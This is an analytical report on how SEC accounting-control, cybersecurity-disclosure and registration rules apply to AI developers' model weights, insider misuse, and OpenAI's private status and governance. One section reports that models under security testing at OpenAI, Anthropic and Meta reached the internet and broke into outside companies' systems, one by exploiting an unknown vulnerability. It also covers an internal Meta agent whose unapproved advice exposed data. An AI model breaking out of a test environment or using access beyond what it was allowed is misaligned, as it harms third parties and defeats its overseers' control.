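SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. Hackers hid malicious code in its Orion product in an attack that came to light in December 2020 and affected thousands of customers. The SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer in October 2023. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) describes Orion as a "crown jewel" asset that brought in 45% of revenue in the first nine months of 2020. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways From the Motion to Dismiss Ruling in SEC v. SolarWinds* quotes the SEC's argument that accounting controls had to let only authorized users access corporate assets, including "computer code and software for distribution to customers".

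Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal district court in Manhattan, dismissed that claim on 18 July 2024. He held that the provision concerns financial accounting, because the word "accounting" limits the kind of control it requires and the terms around it, such as transactions and financial statements, concern the same subject. He accepted that cybersecurity controls are important, but said companies don't have them in order to catch errors in their books. He also objected that the SEC's reading would extend the provision to every system that protects something valuable, so the SEC could regulate the padlocks on a company's storage sheds. He let a fraud claim about SolarWinds' public description of its security go ahead.

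This weakens the argument that the provision covers weights. Software that accounts for nearly half of a company's revenue is about as close to a frontier model as a case from before the AI boom could get.

The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). In November the SEC dropped the whole case instead, and it cannot bring the same claims again. It did not concede the legal point, and its *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) states that the decision "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case". Because the case was dropped, no appeals court reviewed Engelmayer's reading. Other judges don't have to follow it, but they are likely to give it weight because so few courts have considered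 the question.

### What the SEC has done since

The SEC still uses the provision, but in cases about bookkeeping. In December 2024 Entergy, an electric utility, agreed to pay $12 million because its controls did not ensure that it recorded surplus materials accurately. In April 2026 Key Tronic, an electronics manufacturer, and two of its executives settled charges over its books and accounting controls. Cooley's *Key Tronic Case Shows SEC Isn’t Ignoring Controls Violations* (2026) calls this the first non-fraud action against a public company since Paul Atkins became SEC chairman. *SEC’s Recent Public Company Settlement Provides Guidance for Corporate Resolutions*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the agency as "stepping away from untested theories" about internal controls. The SEC does not appear to have treated software or computer systems as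 assets under clause (iii) in any case since Donnelley.

The SEC's current leadership is unlikely to bring such a case. In April the SEC (2026) criticized its predecessors' "aggressive pursuit of novel legal theories", though its main examples concerned staff messaging, crypto firms and securities dealers. Uyeda, one of the Donnelley dissenters, welcomed an end to using enforcement "as a tool for policymaking". The SEC set up a new enforcement unit in August, but Skadden, in *SEC Announces Dedicated Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit* (2026), expects it to concentrate on accounting, disclosure and the controls over them. Randall's *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (2026) reports that actions against public companies fell 71% in the fiscal year that ended in September.

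Later commissioners could revive the broad reading without a new law from Congress, but they would need a company willing to settle or a court that disagreed with Engelmayer.

### The arguments about weights

Model weights would give the SEC a better case than Donnelley's network did. They are probably the most valuable thing a developer owns, and a small group of employees controls access to them. In *SEC v. World-Wide Coin Investments* (1983), a federal court in Georgia found that a rare-coin dealer had violated the provision, partly because it guarded its coins poorly. A developer that left its weights where any employee could copy them would be making a similar mistake.

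Weights also partly meet Peirce and Uyeda's own test. Developers license models to cloud companies, and when the cloud company receives a copy, the weights are the subject of the transaction. In addition, the 1973 standard defines authorization as management's decision to "exchange, transfer, or use assets for specified purposes under specified conditions". An engineer who is allowed to open the weights to fix a fault, but copies them to a private drive, has used them for a purpose that management never authorized.

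The plain wording also supports covering model weights, since clause (iii) refers to "assets" without specifying which. According to *Did the SEC Get it Right in RR Donnelley & Sons?* (2024), Matt Kelly, who writes the blog Radical Compliance, started from that clause when considering whether the SEC might have been right about Donnelley.

But clause (iii) is one of four aims of a system of internal *accounting* controls, and the broad reading gives the word "accounting" almost no effect. Financier Worldwide's *The SEC's 'Swiss Army statute'* likewise finds little support for the SEC's approach in the statute's language, its history or the case law. The coin dealer's stock was inventory, so a missing coin made its accounts wrong, but copying a model's weights doesn't make the developer's accounts wrong. The licensing argument is also weaker than it looks, because most customers pay for a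 model's answers and never receive its weights. Even when a cloud company does get a copy, accounting controls would naturally cover the contract and the fee, and extending them to the server where the developer keeps the original requires a further step. The narrow reading is legally stronger, even if the broad one would be more useful.

### What the weights are worth in the accounts

Model weights usually don't appear on the balance sheet, because a Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) rule, Topic 730, makes companies expense research and development spending immediately. The chips that trained a model do stay on the balance sheet, as equipment, because the company can use them again for other work. If the weights were also listed at a large value, the SEC could argue that guarding them protects the accounts.

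The rules on software make some exceptions that let a company capitalize costs, which means recording them as an asset and spreading them over several years. A model that customers can reach only over the internet would generally fall under the rules for internal-use software, since customers never take possession of it. FASB revised those rules in September 2025. Companies must apply the new version to fiscal years beginning after 15 December 2027 and may adopt it sooner. Under the new version, a company can start capitalizing only when management has committed the money and the project will probably succeed. It must wait if novel or unproven features still leave significant doubt about the project's success. Most frontier training runs involve such doubt, though later work to adapt a proven model might qualify.

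Weights can also gain a book value when one company buys another, because the buyer normally records the acquired technology at fair value. Their recorded value could rise from zero to billions of dollars on the day of the deal. SpaceX's purchase of xAI probably did not have this effect, because companies with the same controlling owner normally keep the old book values when they merge.

It would be strange if the duty to guard model weights depended on whether their owner had trained the model or bought the company that did. Clause (iv) refers to "recorded accountability", but clause (iii) does not mention recorded assets. A fully depreciated machine is still an asset that someone can steal. Weights with a book value of zero may therefore still fall within the provision, but that value leaves the SEC without its easiest answer to Judge Engelmayer.

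### Copied weights and the unlogged insider

Suppose an engineer at a listed developer copies the weights of an unreleased model and takes them away. On the narrow reading, the company has not violated clause (iii), however badly it guarded the files.

On the broad reading, the theft alone would not be enough. The SEC would have to show that the controls fell short of what prudent officials would accept. Judging by the Donnelley order, investigators would probably look for failures such as an alarm about a large outbound transfer that nobody followed up, or a contractor with no instructions about which alerts to pass on. The engineer might be liable too, since the Act separately forbids anyone to knowingly circumvent a company's accounting controls. A penalty like Donnelley's would matter little to any listed frontier developer, though an SEC order would also bring publicity and perhaps shareholder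 lawsuits. If the engineer worked at OpenAI, the provision would not apply on either reading.

The broad reading is much less useful against a chief executive who spends evenings using an unreleased model to plan a campaign against a regulator. Clause (iii) requires access to follow management's authorization, and the chief executive is part of management. If company policy gives senior executives access to every model, the evening sessions comply with the clause. The provision doesn't specify whom management should authorize or for what purposes, and it doesn't expressly require a record of what people do once they have access.

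A company could adopt a policy that allows access only for company business. Private use would then be unauthorized, and on the broad reading, reasonable assurance might require a usage log to detect it. But the executives who write such a policy can also exempt themselves. The board could set the limits instead, and a chief executive who ignored them would be acting without authority. The provision would then support the limits the board had chosen, but it would not require the board to set any.

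Even the narrow reading might require some record of an executive's private use. SEC rules require public companies to disclose top executives' perks once they total $10,000 a year, which is one reason companies track personal flights on corporate jets. Private use of an unreleased model could also count as a perk. If an executive's use cost the company $50,000 in computing, the finance staff would need to know the cost and whether the use was personal, but nothing more. A chief executive who used the model in a campaign against a regulator could say that this was company business.

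## What must public companies disclose about cybersecurity, and would misuse by insiders count?

Since 2023 the SEC has required public companies to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risk, and to report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rules cover any information a company keeps on its systems, so they can apply to the theft of model weights whether or not protecting weights counts as an "accounting" control. But they don't require any particular control, so a developer can comply without keeping a usage log. A senior insider who misuses a model through valid access probably doesn't cause an "incident" under the rules.

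### The yearly account

Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what company reports must contain, requires a public company to describe in its annual report its processes, "if any", for assessing and managing material risks from cybersecurity threats (eCFR, *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*). The description should cover whether the company uses outside assessors or auditors and whether it has a way to spot risks from its suppliers. The company must also disclose whether cybersecurity risks, including those from past incidents, have materially affected the business or are reasonably likely to.

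The other half of Item 106 concerns governance. The company must describe how the board oversees these risks, name any committee responsible, and explain how that committee learns about them. It must also describe management's role, normally by saying who is in charge, what expertise they have, and whether they report to the board.

Because of the words "if any," a company with no such processes has nothing to describe and doesn't have to say that it has none. Several commenters wanted the SEC to make companies say so, but in its adopting release the SEC (2023) decided that investors could infer this from what a company left out. It wrote that the rules were meant "to inform investors, not to influence whether and how companies manage" cybersecurity risk. It also dropped much of what it had first proposed, including descriptions of how companies prevent and detect attacks, how often the board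 discusses cybersecurity, and which directors have expertise in it. One reason was that such details could help attackers.

Nobody outside the company has to check what it discloses about its cybersecurity processes. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify the annual report that contains the disclosure, but the auditor gives no opinion on whether the processes work. Publication still puts some pressure on companies, since few boards would want to tell investors that no director oversees cybersecurity.

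In their early cybersecurity disclosures, the large developers named board committees much like those of any other big company. Alphabet assigned oversight to its board's audit and compliance committee in its report for 2023, and Microsoft described roles for both its full board and its audit committee in its July 2024 report. According to Board Cybersecurity's *Meta Platforms, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2024), Meta's managers reported to the board through an audit and risk oversight committee and a privacy committee, and Guy Rosen, the chief information security officer, led the program.

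Two of the three have since reorganized. Alphabet agreed in 2025 to create a separate risk and compliance committee when it settled a shareholder lawsuit. Meta (2026) reported in its April proxy statement that it had set up an audit and privacy committee and a risk and strategy committee in 2025.

Item 106 doesn't mention model weights or staff use of models. A developer that saw theft of its weights as a material risk would have to describe how it manages that risk, but a general sentence about protecting intellectual property might be enough. It would have to address its staff's private use of a model only if it regarded that use as a cybersecurity threat. SpaceX and Anthropic did not have to make these disclosures when they listed, because the SEC did not extend Item 106 to registration statements. They will first make them in their first annual reports.

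Anything a company does publish must be true, which gives the rules some force. In October 2024 Unisys, an information technology company, agreed to pay $4 million after the SEC found that it had described hacking as a hypothetical risk when it already knew of two intrusions. The fraud claim that survived the judge's ruling in the SolarWinds case also concerned a public description of security. So a listed developer could face a fraud case if it told investors that it recorded and reviewed all staff use of its unreleased models, and did not. Its lawyers' safest course is therefore to avoid such specific promises.

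### The four-day report

Public companies use Form 8-K to report important events between their regular reports. If a company has a material cybersecurity incident, Item 1.05 of the form requires it to describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and any material effects or likely material effects on the business. The company doesn't have to give technical details that would hamper its response, or say whether it has fixed the problem.

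The four business days begin when the company decides that the incident is material, which may be some time after discovery. If staff learn on 1 March that somebody has copied a model's weights, and executives conclude on Tuesday 16 March that the theft is material, the report is due on Monday 22 March, three weeks after the discovery.

The company must make its decision "without unreasonable delay". According to the SEC, a company would break this rule if it deliberately postponed a board committee's meeting or rewrote its procedures to gain time. It also can't wait for a complete investigation if it already knows enough to decide, for instance because the intruders reached what it considers its "crown jewels".

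The SEC treats an incident as material if a reasonable investor would very likely consider it important when deciding whether to buy or sell shares. It declined to set a dollar threshold because reputational harm may be serious but hard to measure. Likely lawsuits and government investigations also count toward materiality. This test is broader than the percentage-of-profit test that auditors use, and a theft that did not affect the company's accounts could easily meet it.

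The US Attorney General can postpone a report that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, a second can add 30 more, and in extraordinary circumstances a third can add 60 on national security grounds. Any longer delay needs the SEC's agreement. The Attorney General might well allow a delay if a foreign government stole a frontier model, so investors could learn of the theft four months late.

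The larger weakness is that Item 1.05 applies only after the company discovers an incident, and doesn't require it to look for one. The duty to maintain disclosure controls helps a little, because it requires a way for staff to pass what they know to the people who write the reports. In 2021 First American Financial, a title insurer, paid a penalty of about $488,000 for lacking one. Its security staff had known for months about a flaw that exposed customers' documents, but the executives who made its public statements had not. If a developer keeps no usage log, its staff may not know about an incident either.

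Microsoft made one of the first reports under Item 1.05. On 12 January 2024 it discovered that hackers had been reading the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff since late November. The US government links the group, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft filed its report on 19 January, four business days after the discovery, allowing for a public holiday. It could have taken longer, since it reported no material effect on its operations and had not yet determined whether the attack would materially affect its finances.

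In March 2024 Microsoft added that the hackers had used information from the emails to get into some of its source code and internal systems. It still reported no material effect. A very large AI developer might reach the same conclusion about stolen model weights, since source code is probably the closest thing an ordinary software company has to them, but the conclusion would be harder to defend. Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run the model, while it would be hard to reproduce Microsoft's products from a few stolen code repositories.

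Other companies also used Item 1.05 for incidents they had not found to be material. In May 2024 the head of the SEC's corporation finance division asked them to use Item 8.01, which covers voluntary announcements, so that investors could tell these incidents from material ones.

### Would the test cases count as incidents?

An occurrence meets the SEC's definition of a "cybersecurity incident" if it is unauthorized, happens on or through the company's information systems, and jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information they hold. In other words, it must threaten to expose information, corrupt it or the systems, or stop the systems from working.

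| Part of the definition | Copied weights | The unlogged insider |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized | Yes | Only if the use broke limits that bound the executive |
| On or through the company's systems | Yes | Yes |
| Threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability | Yes, because the weights are no longer secret | Normally no |

An engineer who copies the weights may have had permission to open the files but not to take them. When the SEC proposed the rules in 2022, its examples of incidents that might require disclosure included one in which someone "exceeded authorized access" and stole intellectual property. The company also can't wait until the thief does damage. The SEC explained in the adopting release that a company whose intellectual property is stolen may foresee harm as others buy the information, and can find the incident material before that happens.

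Whether the theft was material would depend on the developer. Anthropic sells access to a handful of models, so it would struggle to argue that the theft of its best one was immaterial to investors. Alphabet could make that argument more easily because it earns most of its money from advertising.

A chief executive might use an unreleased model in the evenings to produce a campaign against a regulator. The first difficulty in treating this as a cybersecurity incident is that the occurrence must be "unauthorized", a word the SEC did not define. The executive has a valid account and may be the person who decides what others can do with theirs. If the board had limited the model to company business, private use would break that limit, and one could reasonably call it an unauthorized occurrence. Without such a limit, it is hard to say whose permission the executive needed.

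Even a company rule limiting how insiders may use a system might not settle whether misuse counts. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a police sergeant who had searched a license-plate database in exchange for money. His department's rules forbade this, but the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access under the main federal computer-crime law, because he had a right to use that database. The SEC's rule refers to an "occurrence", which is broader than "access", and the SEC wanted companies to read the rule broadly. But a company could still plausibly argue that it did not have to report misuse by its chief executive.

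The last part of the definition is a bigger obstacle because it protects only the company's systems and the information on them. The evening sessions expose no company secrets, corrupt no files and shut nothing down. They harm the regulator instead. The same problem arises if the executive uses the model to find flaws in a rival's network.

Covering up an insider's misuse could count as a cybersecurity incident even if the misuse itself does not. If an executive had staff delete entries from a usage log, the deletion would damage the integrity of the company's records. A company that never kept a log has no entries to delete, so a developer with weaker records may have less to report.

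Investors would surely want to know about a campaign like this, because it could lead to lawsuits, investigations and the loss of the chief executive. But US securities law does not require companies to disclose all material information. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, though a half-truth can. Other rules would require disclosure later, for example once a significant lawsuit began, but by then the story would probably be public.

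The definition doesn't exempt employees as such. Particle.news' *Meta Confirms ‘Sev 1’ Incident* describes how one of Meta's in-house AI agents posted advice on an internal forum without approval. An employee followed it and widened some permissions, which exposed company and user-related data for about two hours to engineers who had no right to see it. The SEC treats accidents as unauthorized occurrences, so this fits the definition well even though no outsiders were involved and nobody meant any harm. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data, and an incident with so little effect would hardly be material.

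### The models that broke into other companies

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had entered outside organizations' systems. At OpenAI, an AI agent found and used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters report. The agent got into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At Anthropic and Meta, configuration errors had given models internet access they were not supposed to have.

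Meta's case is useful here because Meta was the only one of the three companies that was publicly traded at the time. Irregular, an outside testing company, had made an error. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model then broke into another company and changed its internal systems, according to Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Irregular told Reuters that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed and that it did not involve a "sandbox escape". *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reported that Meta learned of the incident from Irregular and promised a full retrospective.

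Meta does not appear to have filed a Form 8-K about the incident in the weeks that followed. In early September, Earnings Feed's *META*, a list of the company's SEC filings, showed no Form 8-K newer than 29 July, a week before the story broke.

Item 1.05 probably didn't require Meta to disclose the break-in, because the harm fell on somebody else's systems. The break-in was unauthorized, even though it began with a mistake, and it arguably happened through Meta's information systems, although Irregular ran the test. The SEC's definition includes systems that a company uses but does not own, because otherwise companies could escape the rule by outsourcing their computing. But Meta would have had an incident of its own only if the open connection had also endangered Meta's information, such as confidential test material, and nothing that Meta or Irregular has said suggests that it did.

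The incident would also have had to be material. Meta (2026) reported $64.6 billion in revenue for the third quarter, so the cost of repairing another company's network would be too small to matter. The best argument for materiality is the political reaction. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Mark Zuckerberg two days after the disclosure, and a group of Republican state attorneys general had already asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in. The SEC counts likely investigations as a material effect, but few shareholders in a company of Meta's size would have sold their shares because of a letter.

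The company that Meta's model attacked, by contrast, had its systems entered and changed without permission, which plainly meets the definition. If that company is public and the damage was material, it had to file a report. The rule can therefore require a report from a model's victim but not from its developer. This makes sense for protecting the victim's investors, but not for finding out what went wrong at the developer.

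Neither Item 106 nor Item 1.05 would have produced most of the information the senator requested in her letter. Blunt Rochester (2026) asked for a time-stamped account of the incident, the model's full instructions and transcripts, and the name of whoever can approve running a model with weaker safeguards. She also asked whether anyone at Meta had monitored the test as it ran, and whether the company had told any federal agency. She called for federal disclosure obligations for tests of this kind, and some newer AI laws do have their own incident-reporting rules.

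Being public did not make Meta noticeably more open than its private rivals. The news outlet The Information broke the story before Meta confirmed it to Fortune (2026) and others. OpenAI, which had no SEC duties, published an update on 4 August about two more cases found by its outside testers, Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Three companies are too few to prove much, and all were under heavy public scrutiny. Still, the disclosures seem to have resulted more from reporters, testers and the companies' own choices than from securities law.

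### Attempts to change the rules

The SEC does not appear to have changed either rule, or formally proposed to, in 2025 or 2026. Item 106 still had its 2023 wording in June 2026. Financial trade groups are pressing for changes. The *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), from SIFMA, the securities industry's main association, and its allies, makes recommendations on cybersecurity disclosure and asks the SEC to apply any changes to the forms that foreign companies use as well.

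According to LexBlog, some associations want the SEC to rescind the incident requirement. They argue that it makes companies disclose incidents before they know enough to help investors, and that shareholders' lawyers then sue over the gaps. Without it, companies would still have to disclose material cybersecurity risks and incidents under the SEC's older rules and guidance, and they could use Item 8.01 to announce an incident voluntarily. The SEC heard similar complaints in 2023 and answered that waiting for the next quarterly report could leave investors uninformed for months.

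The SEC is sympathetic to the associations and could easily propose changes to its cybersecurity disclosure rules next. In May it proposed to rescind its climate disclosure rules. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) presents that proposal as part of Chairman Atkins's wider effort to tie disclosure more closely to materiality and cost. In November the SEC (2026) proposed changes to what companies must publish about executives' and directors' pay.

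If the SEC won't rescind the requirement, the associations want it to adopt the narrower definition that bank regulators use, which requires actual harm to a system or its information. That would exclude near misses, such as a security gap that nobody exploited. Model weights copied out of the company should still count, because their confidentiality has already been lost. The change would make almost no difference for an insider whose use isn't logged, because the bank regulators' definition also concerns harm to systems and information, not what someone does with a system that is working properly.

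## How can OpenAI stay private, and which audit and board duties does it escape?

OpenAI stays outside these rules by raising money privately and keeping the number of shareholders on its register below a legal limit. The limit is easy to stay under because the law normally counts a fund with hundreds of investors as one holder and ignores employees who received shares as pay. OpenAI therefore has no duty under securities law to publish accounts, report on its controls or tell investors about a security incident. It has made promises, mainly to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, that go further on safety than anything in Sarbanes-Oxley, but outsiders can see very little of how it keeps them.

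### Three ways into the reporting system

OpenAI can avoid section 12(b) for as long as it likes by not listing its shares. It can also avoid section 15(d), which applies to companies that sell securities to the public under a registration statement. That section covers bonds as well as shares, so a company that registers a bond issue has to report even if its shares never trade. PwC notes that the reporting duty can lapse after the fiscal year of the offering. This generally happens if the securities have fewer than 300 holders of record.

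OpenAI sells its shares in private placements, which need no registration. These used to be a poor substitute for the stock market, but in March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion privately, more than either SpaceX or Anthropic raised in its record public offering. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the money gave the company flexibility on when to list (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Private investors' willingness to fund the company has limits, though. On 1 December EconoTimes reported that OpenAI was seeking new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from at least $1.4 trillion in September, and had not yet completed the round.

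Section 12(g) can force a company to register with the SEC. OpenAI passed the $10 million asset test long ago, so only its number of holders of record matters. To avoid registering, it must have fewer than 2,000 holders in total and fewer than 500 who are not accredited investors. A company that is at or above either limit on the last day of its fiscal year has 120 days to register, as the SEC explains in the rule that implemented the current limits. If OpenAI were at or above either limit on 31 December 2026, it would have to register by 30 April 2027.

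### How 11,000 investors become 272 holders

A holder of record is a person or organization whose name appears on the company's list of shareholders. A broker that holds shares for many customers counts as one holder, according to Ward and Smith's *Exchange Act Registration and Reporting Triggers*. A pooled vehicle, a company or partnership through which many investors buy shares together, normally counts as one holder too. The SEC lets a company leave out of its count anyone who received shares under an employee compensation plan in an offering exempt from registration.

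Suppose a private AI developer has the following shareholders, all of whom own the same class of shares. The numbers are invented.

| Shareholders | People or organizations with a stake | Holders that count |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit parent | 1 | 1 |
| Large technology company | 1 | 1 |
| Funds and companies that invest directly | 150 | 150 |
| Wealthy individuals who invest directly | 100 | 100 |
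| 20 pooled vehicles with 300 investors each | 6,000 | 20 |
| Current and former employees paid in shares | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | 11,252 | 272 |

This company can stay private because it doesn't have to count its employees or the investors behind the pooled vehicles as holders. Counting only the employees would bring it to 5,272 holders, and counting only the investors would bring it to 6,252, both far over the limit.

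The company can also limit the number of holders over time. Private companies usually reserve the right to block sales of their shares. When employees want cash, the company can arrange for them to sell to a few large funds, so thousands of sales add only five or six new holders.

Pooled vehicles can also own one another. Before Anthropic listed, the fund Destiny Tech100 held an interest in it through a separate company, Magnitude ANC III. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that the fund valued this interest at $134 million, about 18% of its assets. Destiny's own shares trade on a stock exchange, so anyone with a brokerage account could own a small indirect interest in Anthropic without appearing on its shareholder register.

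To prevent abuse of this system, an SEC rule requires a company to count the people behind an ownership arrangement if it knows, or has reason to know, that investors are using the arrangement primarily to get around the reporting rules. But pooled vehicles have other uses, such as giving small investors access to large deals, so it is hard to prove that one is used mainly to avoid the rules. SEC staff reported to Congress on the problem in 2012. According to Widener Law, they recognized that such vehicles might combine the holdings of many non-accredited investors but concluded that they had too little information to ask for new powers.

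### Google and Facebook under the older limit

Before 2012, a company had to register once it had 500 holders of record, accredited or not, and employees who held shares counted toward that number. The asset threshold was already $10 million, which the SEC had set in 1996.

Google paid its employees partly in stock and had more than 500 holders by the end of 2003. Its 120-day deadline fell on 29 April 2004, and it filed for its public offering that day. Its founders told prospective investors that the deadline had sped up their decision.

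Facebook stayed private longer. In 2008 SEC staff agreed that it need not register the restricted stock units, or promises of future shares, that it gave employees. In January 2011 Goldman Sachs offered its clients a pooled vehicle that would invest up to $1.5 billion in Facebook, then restricted the offer to investors outside the United States after heavy publicity. Facebook said that month that it had expected to pass 500 holders during 2011 even without Goldman's investment, and that it would start publishing financial reports by 30 April 2012. It filed for its offering in February 2012 and listed in May. Six weeks before the listing, President Obama signed the JOBS Act, which raised the limit to 2,000 holders and excluded employees' shares from the count.

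The old rule required Google and Facebook to publish reports, but not to list their shares. However, a company that must disclose its finances anyway has lost one of the main reasons for staying private, so it may as well raise money from the public. Under today's rules, both companies could probably have waited years longer to list. Google was worth about $23 billion when it listed and Facebook about $104 billion. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation is nearly seven times the two combined.

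### The duties one by one

Crossing the holder limit alone would not subject OpenAI to all of a listed company's duties. The table shows which duties would then apply, and what OpenAI has now.

| Duty of a listed developer | Would it apply if OpenAI crossed the holder limit without listing? | What OpenAI has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Publish audited accounts | Yes | Audited accounts that it does not publish |
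| Management's yearly report on financial controls | Yes, from the second annual report | No public report, though it can test its controls privately |
| Auditor attestation of those controls | Probably not | No public opinion from its auditor on its controls |
| Officer certifications | Yes | Private assurances to its auditor and investors |
| Independent audit committee | No, because this is a listing rule | A committee of independent directors, which it promised California |
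| Four-day reports of material cybersecurity incidents | Yes | Voluntary announcements, and any reports that other laws or its contracts require |
| Internal accounting controls, including those over access to assets | Yes | Controls that it chooses, or that its auditor and investors press for |

The attestation requirement depends on public float, and unlisted shares have no market price, so even very large unlisted companies are usually exempt. Many property funds that sell shares to the public without listing them are exempt for this reason. Crossing the holder limit would give outsiders much more information about OpenAI, but it would not require an independent auditor to test the company's controls.

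Investors who put billions into a private company normally negotiate for audited accounts and written assurances about the business. OpenAI's contracts with its investors aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much those investors require. An investor can waive a contractual promise or choose not to enforce it, whereas a public company's chief executive can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false report.

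Some of what OpenAI does is voluntary. In November, for example, it announced that four outside organizations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

OpenAI also escapes the rule that a public company must generally disclose any transaction above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest. Outsiders learned about several such transactions at OpenAI from evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an assessment by critics of the company, lists a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. It says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Greg Brockman, its president, and Adam D'Angelo, a director, all owned shares in Cerebras. It puts Altman's total stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. These interests are not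 evidence of wrongdoing, and disinterested directors may have approved each deal properly.

### The audited accounts that leaked

OpenAI had its 2025 accounts audited but did not publish them. In June 2026 the journalist Ed Zitron reported figures from them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. He shared the figures with the Financial Times, which confirmed them with people familiar with the matter. OpenAI declined to comment.

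The accounts show revenue of about $13 billion and spending of $34 billion, including about $19 billion on research and development, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO* (2026). The net loss attributable to OpenAI was about $39 billion, up from $5 billion in 2024.

Most of that loss involved no cash spending. Before OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its investors held rights that they could convert into shares, and accounting rules treated these rights as liabilities. The rights gained value as the company did, which produced a charge of roughly $30 billion. Without this and other non-cash costs, such as shares paid to staff, the loss was $8 billion. This explanation came from one unnamed person who spoke to the Financial Times.

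A public company would have explained the charge in the notes to its accounts, where anyone could check it. For OpenAI, outsiders have several different figures. *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026) gives an operating loss of $20.9 billion, while Cape Fear Advisors gives a net loss of $60.4 billion. The higher figure may include losses that belonged to other holders, but that is a guess. Garfinkle wrote that she was inclined to reserve judgment on numbers she had not seen.

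Other companies' filings provide some of the information that a private developer does not publish. Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 SEC filings that mentioned Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, while it was still private. Anthropic wrote none of them, and most came from funds that held its shares. Such filings can reveal what a private developer pays for computing or what its shares are worth, but a supplier or fund has no reason to describe the developer's internal controls.

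If OpenAI's finance staff wrongly recorded a $3 billion training run as equipment, its auditor would have a fair chance of noticing, because audits of private companies also check large balances. But the auditor would not publish an opinion on the controls that had failed, and OpenAI could correct the accounts and tell only the investors and lenders entitled to see them.

### A company under a charity's control

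OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since the restructuring, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation and the business OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation initially held 26% of the business, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation's and Microsoft's percentages have probably fallen since, because OpenAI has sold a lot of new stock.

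The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove directors, but *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that this right is not exclusive. The statement comes from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's original plan to free the business from the nonprofit.

OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty, and at an unlisted company they must together hold at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, that is about $17 billion worth. At a listed benefit corporation such as Anthropic, $2 million worth is enough. The company must also report to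 stockholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report.

### What OpenAI promised Delaware and California

State attorneys general supervise charities, which gave them leverage over OpenAI's restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes that Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, and that OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments, which the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out in most detail.

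Some of these resemble a stock exchange's rules. Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, and so must every member of its audit and risk, compensation, and nominating committees. On paper, OpenAI has promised more board independence than the exchange rules require of SpaceX, a listed rival that needs only an independent audit committee because it is a controlled company.

However, OpenAI Group's board decides for itself which directors are independent, whereas an exchange sets specific tests for listed companies. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, had joined both boards, and NeoFeed, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that he would chair the audit committee. BNY is a significant OpenAI customer, which Not For Private Gain (2026) describes as a possible conflict of interest. Vince would probably pass a listed company's test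 too. Nasdaq generally disqualifies a customer's executive only if the customer's payments exceed 5% of the company's revenue, or about $650 million for OpenAI in 2025. Not For Private Gain also asks OpenAI to disclose which directors it considers independent and who sits on the three committees, which a listed company would have to do.

OpenAI's safety commitments have no counterpart in securities law. When OpenAI Group's directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the business develops and deploys models, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds permit it. The Sarbanes-Oxley rules give a listed company's audit committee no such power. The safety committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's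 board but may attend all of OpenAI Group's board meetings.

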